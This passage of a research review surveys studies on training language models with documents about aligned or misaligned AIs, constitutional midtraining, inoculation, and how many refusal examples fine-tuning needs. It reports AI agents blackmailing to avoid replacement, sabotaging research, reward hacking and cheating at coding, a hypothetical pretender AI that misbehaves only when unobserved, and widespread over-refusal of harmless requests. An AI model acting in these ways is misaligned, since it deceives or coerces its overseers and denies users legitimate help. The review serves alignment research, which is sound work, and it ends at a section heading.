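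Even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 updates during midtraining, and misalignment rates usually settled near their final values early in that stage. The first 2,000 updates would have included only about 84 million tokens of documents.

### What post-training left

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The aligned documents still made a difference, but much of the advantage of late insertion disappeared. The model that saw them in the final stage rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, slightly worse than the model that saw them throughout.

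Which of those two models did better depended on the prompt and the pretraining data. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were almost identical, at 9.4% and 9.3%. When the models were pretrained on filtered text and tested without that prompt, the one given documents in the final stage did better, at 11.9% against 15.6%. Adding documents only in midtraining was worse than either approach in most comparisons.

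Post-training was at a disadvantage in this experiment because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions tested deception and power-seeking. Olmo 3 7B, which had more extensive post-training and none of the added documents, also scored 15.2% on the same questions. Better post-training may therefore achieve much of what the documents did. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the organisation behind the study now says that alignment pretraining is not a universal solution once a model goes through production post-training.

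The strangest result is that the model that saw misaligned documents throughout training had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the unfiltered model (26.9% against 34.9%). The same reversal appeared on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. But the models that saw misaligned documents only late in training ended up worse than the unfiltered model. If this explanation is right, the benefit requires either early exposure or many more misaligned documents, and the experiment doesn't show which. The researchers also have no clear explanation for why the first model's misalignment rate dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Each condition was run only once, so the reversal could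 be due to chance.

After further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless data (multiple-choice questions and Python code), all the models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. In a December 2025 draft, Tice and colleagues had reported that the unfiltered and misaligned models returned to their base rates under such training, while models trained on aligned documents stayed safe. They withdrew this claim after a larger test, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The aligned documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice makes a model behave badly in general. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* later found that conflicting examples making up 2% of a fine-tuning set could override 190 million tokens of documents.

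### Content or order

In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter asked whether the lasting effect came from when the model saw the documents or from what they contained. To test this, the commenter proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents, then applying the same post-training and further fine-tuning. The commenter saw about a 50% chance that the effect would persist similarly, and suspected that much of it came from the documents' closeness to the test questions. The researchers agreed the experiment was worth running. They added that a practical reason to include the documents earlier is that developers want to save the last part of training for capabilities.

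The final-stage models in the published paper come close to that experiment, and their results suggest that content matters more than order. A model that had finished ordinary pretraining and midtraining got nearly the full benefit from 500 million tokens of documents added afterwards. The fine-tuning result has also been withdrawn, and the unfiltered model proved just as stable, so there are fewer results that order might explain. *Constitutional Midtraining*, a later study of documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, examines whether the order of those documents within midtraining matters in addition to their presence.

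The midtraining and final-stage models were trained on the same documents, but their rates after post-training were 24.2% and 15.2%. Unless that gap is chance variation between runs, the documents' position or concentration in training mattered as well as their content.

### Costs and limits of the evidence

The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests from 49% to 45% when added throughout, and to 47% when added late. Some scores fell further than the average. Adding the documents throughout lowered scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%, and adding them late lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53% to 47%. Misaligned documents added throughout also lowered the average, to 46%, so the drop may have little to do with teaching good behaviour. It could come from diluting a carefully tuned web corpus with synthetic text,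 or from chance.

Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any run with a different random seed, so their error ranges reflect only variation across the eight wordings of each question. A gap as large as 45% against 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, particularly since aligned documents lowered the rate at every position and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the same ordering of aligned, baseline and misaligned models on these questions. Differences of a few percentage points between start times are much less reliable.

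The two-choice format is a more basic limitation. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, which can choose right or wrong ones on request. The test still tracks misbehaviour to some extent, because models that the researchers made broadly misaligned through harmful fine-tuning scored much worse on it.

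A critic in another online discussion argued that documents about good behaviour can't distinguish an aligned AI from one that is only pretending. In Bayesian terms, the odds between the two change only if one of them makes the documents more likely:

new odds of pretending = old odds × (probability of the documents if pretending ÷ probability if aligned)

If a pretender would behave identically in every story, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A defender of the approach replied that developers could write stories in which an AI passes up many chances to seize power over many years. If a pretender had a 0.9 probability of passing up each chance, twenty chances would cut the odds to 12% of their original value. The critic was concerned about a pretender that acts only when it is sure nobody is testing it, in situations that no training document describes. For such a pretender,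 the fraction stays at 1 however many stories the developer adds, and a two-choice question would not reveal the difference.

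## Whether document training holds up in larger models and through reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues tested AI stories mainly with two-choice questions, on 6.9-billion-parameter models that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Companies train larger models, put them through long periods of reinforcement learning and let them act on their own with tools. Three studies from 2026 came closer to those conditions, but their results conflict. OpenAI found that the documents' effect mostly faded on questions that didn't resemble them. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a large reduction in blackmail and reported that the benefit of documents lasts through reinforcement learning. *Constitutional Midtraining*, led by a doctoral student at Oxford, found that only some of the gains lasted.

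### AI stories before reasoning training

OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

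The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The experiment therefore shows how much of that effect remains after training for capability alone. The three finished models scored about the same on science and programming tests.

| Tests | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | The questions from Tice and colleagues | Best after aligned documents, worst after misaligned ones |
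| Chat | Seven tests, including deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's written rules | Aligned and misaligned documents about equal on five of seven |
| Agent tasks | Secret rule-breaking, and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

Even on the two-choice questions, the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and they were smaller still on the textbook questions that no document matched. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the original models had, which left less room for documents to raise that rate.

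In the chat results, models trained on either aligned or misaligned documents behaved clearly better than the model trained on no such documents, both on the blackmail test and on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. The model trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents on the blackmail test, but worse on the well-being benchmark. The researchers suggest that the documents helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, whichever way the AIs in them behaved.

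Without the misaligned documents, the blackmail result would have looked like evidence that stories about good AIs produce good AIs. Comparing models trained on the aligned documents with models trained on neither kind measures the combined effect of the documents' subject and message. Only the comparison between aligned and misaligned documents isolates the effect of the message. The benefit shared by both kinds of document could also have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, since many of the documents describe AIs in situations that resemble safety tests. OpenAI did not check for this.

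Results on the agent tasks were mixed. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsified logs, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

### Documents about a written constitution

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a long text about how they should think, behave and weigh competing goals. For *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho and colleagues extracted 40 values from it and had a language model write documents about them. They then trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, on a mix of half these documents and half general pretraining text. Mixing in earlier training text is called replay and is meant to limit forgetting. They trained a control model on only the general text. According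 to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, the aim is for models to absorb the principles more deeply, as part of how they come to understand the world.

The researchers varied two features of the documents. One was whether they included written deliberation, passages that reason explicitly about the values at stake. The full corpus of 394 million tokens combines a version with these passages (258 million) and a version of the same documents without them (137 million). Each model was trained on only one version, so none was trained on the full 394 million tokens.

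The researchers also varied the order of the training text. They measured how similar the text about each value was to the text about all the others, and treated the values with the most similar text as the most foundational. This gave four groups: core ethics, then identity and well-being, then safe conduct at work, then honesty. They trained some models on the groups in that order and others on all four mixed together throughout.

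The researchers tested every model after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. In the blackmail test, an AI agent learns that a company plans to replace it, and the agent could try to prevent this by blackmailing someone.

| Test | After midtraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, compared with the control | 18.5 points lower | 18.7 points lower | 17.5 points lower |
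| Questions on the trained values | Better | Better | Better |
| New AI safety questions | Better | Better | Better |
| Behaving the same when unmonitored | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |
| Holding firm under two turns of pressure | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |
| Resolving conflicts between values | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |

Supervised fine-tuning made every model blackmail more, including the control, but the models that had trained on the documents stayed about as far below the control as before.

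Cho and colleagues suggest that the lasting gains concern what a model does by default, while the gains that fade require it to resist pressure within the conversation. Blackmail does not fit this division well, because the threat of replacement is also a form of pressure. In the two-turn test, however, someone argues with the model after it has answered. Fine-tuning on conversations may teach a model to give in to such arguments, but the experiment did not test this guess.

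The order of the documents had either no effect or one that disappeared after later training. The comparison isolates order well, since the models saw the same documents in the same amounts within the same stage. But it is a weak test of whether order can ever matter, because the four groups hardly differed on the measure used to rank them, with average similarities from 0.63 down to 0.58, and similarity of wording may have little to do with which values a model needs to learn first. The researchers are also cautious about this null result.

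Right after midtraining, models trained on written deliberation more often chose compliant but ethically worse options when values conflicted, and more often chose the honest option over the ethical one. Neither change lasted. These models had also trained on nearly twice as many tokens without doing better, which hints that 137 million tokens were already enough to produce whatever effect these documents can have.

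Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall. The study's main gap is that no model received the same constitutional material during supervised fine-tuning instead of midtraining, so the gains may not depend on midtraining. None of the models went through reinforcement learning.

### Teaching reasons instead of actions

Kutasov and colleagues began by asking why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios where they were threatened with replacement. Nearly all of these models' safety training had been chat without tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar agent scenarios, the models fell back on what they had learned from pretraining text about how AIs behave. They supported this with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

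The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like those in the tests. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that declined to use them. The table gives the average misalignment rate across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
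|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in situations much like the test, helped surprisingly little. For a second set with better responses, the researchers added instructions about ethics and openness to the prompt while generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The model took the right action in both sets, but in the second it also explained its values. The improvement from 15% with the first set to 3% with the second therefore comes from the content of the responses, and it was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples.

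In the advice data, a person has the ethical problem and the AI only helps them think it through. One user, for example, designs security for a power grid and asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas built to resemble the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the responses mattered too. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, the misalignment rate was 19%.

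Anthropic's released models illustrate the risk of training on data that resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, so they don't show whether midtraining is the right stage for such material. But a few million tokens of one kind of text can match dozens of times as many of another, so raw token counts are a poor guide when comparing studies of documents.

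### Remembering the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues then trained base models on documents before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories in which an AI acts admirably, few of which resembled the test scenarios. A large mixture of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misalignment. In another experiment, adding 30 million tokens of stories about emotionally steady AIs to the other documents reduced blackmail and related misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

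A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, the researchers gave many experimental models factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail test. Models that recalled more facts also gave answers closer to the constitution and blackmailed less. The later fine-tuning used only a small set of generic conversations, so the researchers conclude that the models had internalised the content to some degree.

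This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models had trained on different amounts of text. Training on more documents could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail, so the two would be correlated even if recall had no effect on blackmail. A stronger test would compare models with equal recall that had trained on different kinds of document. The researchers also report that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap, a sign of incomplete internalisation, remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

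Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits the team wanted it to have. The first midtrained versions could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Eventually, midtraining improved behaviour on most of the team's four safety tests, while supervised fine-tuning improved it on all four. Changes to the documents seemed to help, such as deciding in advance how each document would show a trait and why, but the team did not test these changes separately.

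Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents, but the difference was smaller for open-ended questions. They suggest that models usually learn facts about the world from ordinary prose, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims could teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

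### What lasted through reinforcement learning

For the reinforcement learning test, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model in the same class as Claude Haiku. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents, and then each received either generic fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmlessness, or fine-tuning on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on documents performed better than the fourth at the start of reinforcement learning and kept their lead throughout.

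Here the rewards pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The result shows that the two effects add up, which is useful to a developer who plans to use both, but it doesn't show that the effect of the documents would survive rewards for something else. The researchers acknowledge this, and do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the alignment pretraining study, makes the same criticism and adds that the post lacks the detail needed to replicate the result.

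### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Documents | Tokens per model | Later training | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stories of AIs choosing well or badly | 340 million | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning | Less than with no documents, after either kind |
| *Constitutional Midtraining* | Texts about the constitution's values | 137 or 258 million | Supervised fine-tuning, then school mathematics | About 18 points less at each stage |
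| Kutasov and colleagues | Texts about the constitution, plus stories | Over 300 million in the largest sets | Generic fine-tuning; harmlessness training in a separate test | From 65% to 19% |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. All three used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and the documents reduced blackmail in each. OpenAI reached a negative conclusion because it ran many more tests, most of which showed no advantage for aligned documents, and because its misaligned documents also reduced blackmail. The other two studies used no documents about badly behaved AIs, so some of their gains could also come from the documents' subject rather than their message.

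The amount of training text can't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI's models saw more than those in *Constitutional Midtraining*. A better explanation may be that OpenAI didn't use replay, which mixes earlier training data in with the new documents. Without it, a model can more easily treat the unusual text as a separate subject. But no one has compared the same documents with and without replay, and effects have also been fragile in experiments that used it.

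Content probably matters more. A story shows an AI making one choice, whereas a constitution states the principle behind many. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that a stated principle can affect a model's choices on other topics. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight model on different sets of documents. One set attributed a taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other attributed the same taste to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Only the documents could have caused this difference, which held on average over four training runs.

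The contrast with OpenAI's material is one of degree, though, because Tice and colleagues' stories also give the AI's reasons for its choice.

The biggest difference was in the later training. Li and colleagues found that documents work best when combined with examples of the behaviour they explain. The table shows misalignment rates for two open models from Alibaba in scenarios where an AI agent faces replacement. The documents totalled 41 million tokens.

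| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone had a much weaker effect than training on both documents and examples. After the documents, OpenAI's models were trained only on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no such examples, which may be a large part of why so little of the effect showed up in chat and agent tests.

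Li and colleagues also found a limit that fits OpenAI's result. They varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. When examples were few, models trained without the documents needed 10 to 60 times as many to match models trained with them. With many examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions were close to zero misalignment by then, so the test could no longer show a difference. Still, the advantage of documents may shrink in models that go through a lot of reasoning training.

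### When later training points the other way

The hardest test of document training is later training that favours different behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests this in an artificial setting where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments where both policies give the same answer, and tested them on cases where the policies disagree.

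After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of these cases. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. Both versions discussed the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the change.

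The same study compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, using a different model with 26 billion weights. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and both the charter-trained model and the control learned to favour the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A check on memorisation should look for this outcome, where a model can still quote the charter but no longer acts on it.

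Training on charter documents improved compliance with rules that were left out of the fine-tuning examples, but not reliably enough for a developer to depend on it. The researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-weight Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

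*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used rewards that directly contradicted a constitution. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, the constitution's five rules through documents, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a judge that scored how well it followed them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking a rule. In one version, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests that took a particular form, starting some runs before the judge stage and others after it. In the other, a model that had been through all three stages worked on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating.

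The earlier training slowed the model's shift toward harmful answers but did not stop it. Halfway through, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some other prompts held the final rate to 65%. The trained models also learned to cheat at coding. A model that had never learned the rule against harm was slowed about as much as the others, so the delay had little to do with the rule's content.

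Some effects survived. The trained models still cheated less than the original on written tasks that didn't resemble the coding environments, and lying barely increased after the training on harmful requests. But in 92% of their harmful answers, the trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Training on rules may have given the models more material for excuses. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of documents, since every trained model also had supervised fine-tuning on the rules and some had the judged reinforcement learning. But even these combinations offered little protection, so documents alone are unlikely to offer more.

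O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, got better results by giving the model an explanation for the bad training instead of a rule against it. They trained Nemotron 3 Super on 300 million tokens of documents, with an equal amount of replay. The documents describe AIs that misbehave in a special testing mode, named by a newly invented token, and behave well everywhere else. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice when the prompt placed it in that mode, and tested it outside the mode. On a range of other safety tests, its misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained without the documents.

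This also worked when reinforcement learning rewarded the dangerous advice. Misalignment outside the special mode stayed low in every run when the documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, but documents about a single kind only delayed its spread. However, after supervised fine-tuning, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented token, raised misalignment on the other tests from 17% to 37%. A simpler method, telling the model in ordinary words during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, worked about as well or better in most comparisons.

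A developer can use this approach only for training data they already suspect, because the prompt has to mark it. Khursheed and colleagues gave the model no indication that the rewarded behaviour belonged to a special situation, and a developer who doesn't notice a flawed reward wouldn't either.

### How much text, and in how large a model

The effect of training on more documents depends on what the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as their corpus grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller corpora also differed somewhat in content. O'Brien and colleagues trained nine models on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of new documents, keeping the other settings fixed, and found a turning point.

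| Tokens of documents | Dangerous advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

Ten million tokens had little effect. The researchers suggest that with very large amounts, the model learns the descriptions of misbehaviour better than the statement that confines them to one mode. Documents that show only good behaviour would not have this problem, so this result is no reason to expect a similar turning point with a constitutional corpus. The extra tokens came from new documents, so the experiment tests the effect of more data, not of repetition.

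Larger models do not consistently respond more strongly to document training. With settings chosen for the 120-billion-weight model, the documents from O'Brien and colleagues did not work consistently in a related model with 30 billion weights and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model with 4 billion weights showed no effect at any dose up to 50 million tokens. Settings that work at one size may need retuning at another, so a failure in a large model could be due to poor settings rather than a method that doesn't scale.

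### Separating position from content

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to explain lasting effects by the order of training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers on the subject. They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions and scored the models' answers to 26 questions about animals.

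| Unrelated examples | After documents | After questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The large initial advantage is hard to attribute to the format, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as many tokens to learn from. The advantage's later disappearance is the more useful result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effects Tice and colleagues found lasted better, and suggest that their own faded because they added the documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned. But another of their experiments started from the base model, and supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too, so the order of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The small amount of document training, 5 million tokens, is at least as plausible an explanation.

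In that second experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded general helpfulness did not reduce compassion. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that the effects of documents about reward hacking more often survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. These findings seem to contradict the crew assignment results, where reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect more, but the tasks differ. A reward for general helpfulness gives a model little reason to change how it talks about animals. In the crew assignments, the model could earn every reward by learning the simpler policy of picking the cheapest crew, without using the charter.

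Google DeepMind also suspects that order matters. Its team had more success with midtraining when it started from a pretrained model than from a post-trained one, which tended to lose its chat and tool-use skills. The team changed several other things at the same time and calls this explanation speculative.

No study in this group places the same documents at different training stages and then gives every model the same reinforcement learning. *Constitutional Midtraining* isolates the effect of topic order within one stage, but not the effect of which stage is used. OpenAI tried only one position in training and lists earlier positions as future work. Tice and colleagues came closest by placing the same documents in either midtraining or a final stage, but the concentration of the documents also differed between the two, and no reinforcement learning followed.

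A clean experiment would train several copies of a model on the same 300 million tokens, at the same share of the training mix, either in pretraining, in midtraining or after supervised fine-tuning. A matching set of models would be trained on misaligned documents, to separate the effect of what the documents say from the effect of their topic. The experiment would then apply two kinds of reinforcement learning, one neutral and one that rewards misbehaviour. The pretraining condition would be the most expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch. Geodesic Research says it is moving away from full pretraining runs, partly because midtraining lets it work on larger and more capable open models, and partly because AI companies have told it that midtraining methods are easier to adopt.

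## How many refusal and honesty examples fine-tuning needs

The previous experiments used documents totaling millions of tokens, but supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests with a few hundred short conversations. Keeping the model from also refusing harmless requests is harder, and depends at least as much on the wording of the refusals and the rest of the training mix as on the number of refusals. There is no comparable figure for honesty, partly because the word covers several abilities that need different data.

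### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many safety examples early open models needed. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand.

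Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, which made up 0.5% of the training data. It fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%). The researchers truncated examples to 512 tokens, so 500 contain at most 256,000 tokens. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But after training on 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

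Every added example was new and the number of passes was capped at four throughout, so the experiment varies the number of distinct examples, not repetition. The number of examples and their share of the training mix rose together, so the results don't show which caused the over-refusal.

The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. The number of examples is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how closely they resemble the requests the model will face.

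### What a stock phrase teaches

Most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two. They fine-tuned four base models on 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples combined with 1,024 general instructions. One version of the data kept only the phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", another kept only the explanation, and a third kept both. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

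| Safety examples | Phrase only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| 512 | 68% | 29% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 34% | 66% |

With 256 examples, the model complied with 2% to 6% of plainly harmful requests, depending on the version and the test. With 2,048, it complied with 0% to 2%. Using eight times as many examples therefore made the model only slightly safer, and with the phrase alone it raised over-refusal by 28 percentage points.

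In the other three models, over-refusal after training on explanations alone still rose by 9 to 15 points between the smallest and largest doses, though it stayed well below the rates for the other two versions.

These rates are much higher than the 2023 results suggest for 256 examples. The refusals came from the same dataset, but here they made up 20% of the mix, which suggests that the proportion of refusals matters more than their number. The scoring was also stricter, because the judge counted a helpful answer with an ethical disclaimer as a refusal. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, which went through far more post-training, refused 17% of the same harmless requests and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones.

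The examples were all different, but hundreds of responses began with nearly the same words. The model probably over-refuses because it can predict this opening phrase from a single word in the request, such as "kill" or "shoot". It needs more of the request to predict an explanation that counterfeiting money is illegal. Kim and Kim checked which words most influenced the start of the response on one set of harmless prompts. The risky-sounding word had the most influence in 61% of cases after training on the phrase and explanation together, and in none after training on explanations alone.

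Two further tests suggest that repeating the same phrase causes much of the over-refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, in front of every explanation, over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%. It fell from 60% to 45% when they replaced the usual refusal phrase with 15 different wordings and kept the explanations.

They also tried adding the refusal phrase to only the 51 or so of the 256 examples whose harmful request contained a chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. With other keywords, it stayed at 88% or above. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with harmless requests about money fell whichever keyword they chose.

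A developer who wants to keep the phrase can reduce over-refusal by moving it to the end of the response, which lowered the rate in Llama from 60% to 44%. Explanations that named the requested act also led to less over-refusal than generic ones (25% against 37%). Training on explanations alone made Llama slightly more likely to comply with one set of malicious instructions, at 6% compared with 2% when the phrase was included. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the two versions did about equally well.

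OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, rather than relying on hard refusals. It argued that training focused on refusals is brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent.

### Harmless requests in the mix

Training only on refusals very quickly makes models refuse harmless prompts too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models that can use Arabic this way. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two reached that level within 30.

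Mixing in helpful answers restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the best share of refusals differed between models. ALLaM refused 28% of harmless prompts when refusals made up 30% of the data. At 5%, it refused 18% of harmless prompts and still refused 92% of harmful ones. Fanar, another Arabic-centred model, refused only 79% of harmful prompts at the same 5%. With the best mixes Zbib and colleagues found, models refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. They did not fully equalise the amount of training, so these figures are starting points rather than measurements of the share's effect alone. They also compared several orderings of the data and found no benefit, but their software reshuffled the examples during training, so the experiment did not test order.

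*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why refusals spread. Training on harmful requests changes the model's weights mostly along a few directions, and those changes also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that look similar. For 70% to 84% of the wrongly refused requests tested, this effect was larger than that of the rest of the update, which guarantees a move towards refusal under the paper's approximation. The proportion did not decline over five epochs, so further passes would keep moving the model towards refusing such requests. However, the approximation's predictions correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes.

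Harmless examples can counteract over-refusal, particularly if they closely resemble the harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Four epochs on about 40,000 refusals raised its refusal of persuasion requests from 9% to 85%. Unsafe responses also fell from 26% to 0.1% on three general safety tests that had little to do with politics. But the model's refusal of harmless prompts on a standard over-refusal test rose from 2% to 74%.

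The researchers then wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. One pair consists of a harmless question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a harmful request for an argument condemning the force. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful partners fell only from 92% to 88%. In a related comparison, adding such prompts left the over-refusal rate on the standard test unchanged at 13%. The prompts apparently correct over-refusal on the subjects they cover, and other kinds of over-refusal need other examples.

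Over-refusal also seems to depend on which model writes the answers to harmless prompts. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues measured 15% over-refusal when another model had written the answers to about 5,000 harmless prompts, and 5% when they used answers from the model they were training. They had also checked the second set for refusals, so the improvement could come from either change.

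### Better refusals instead of more

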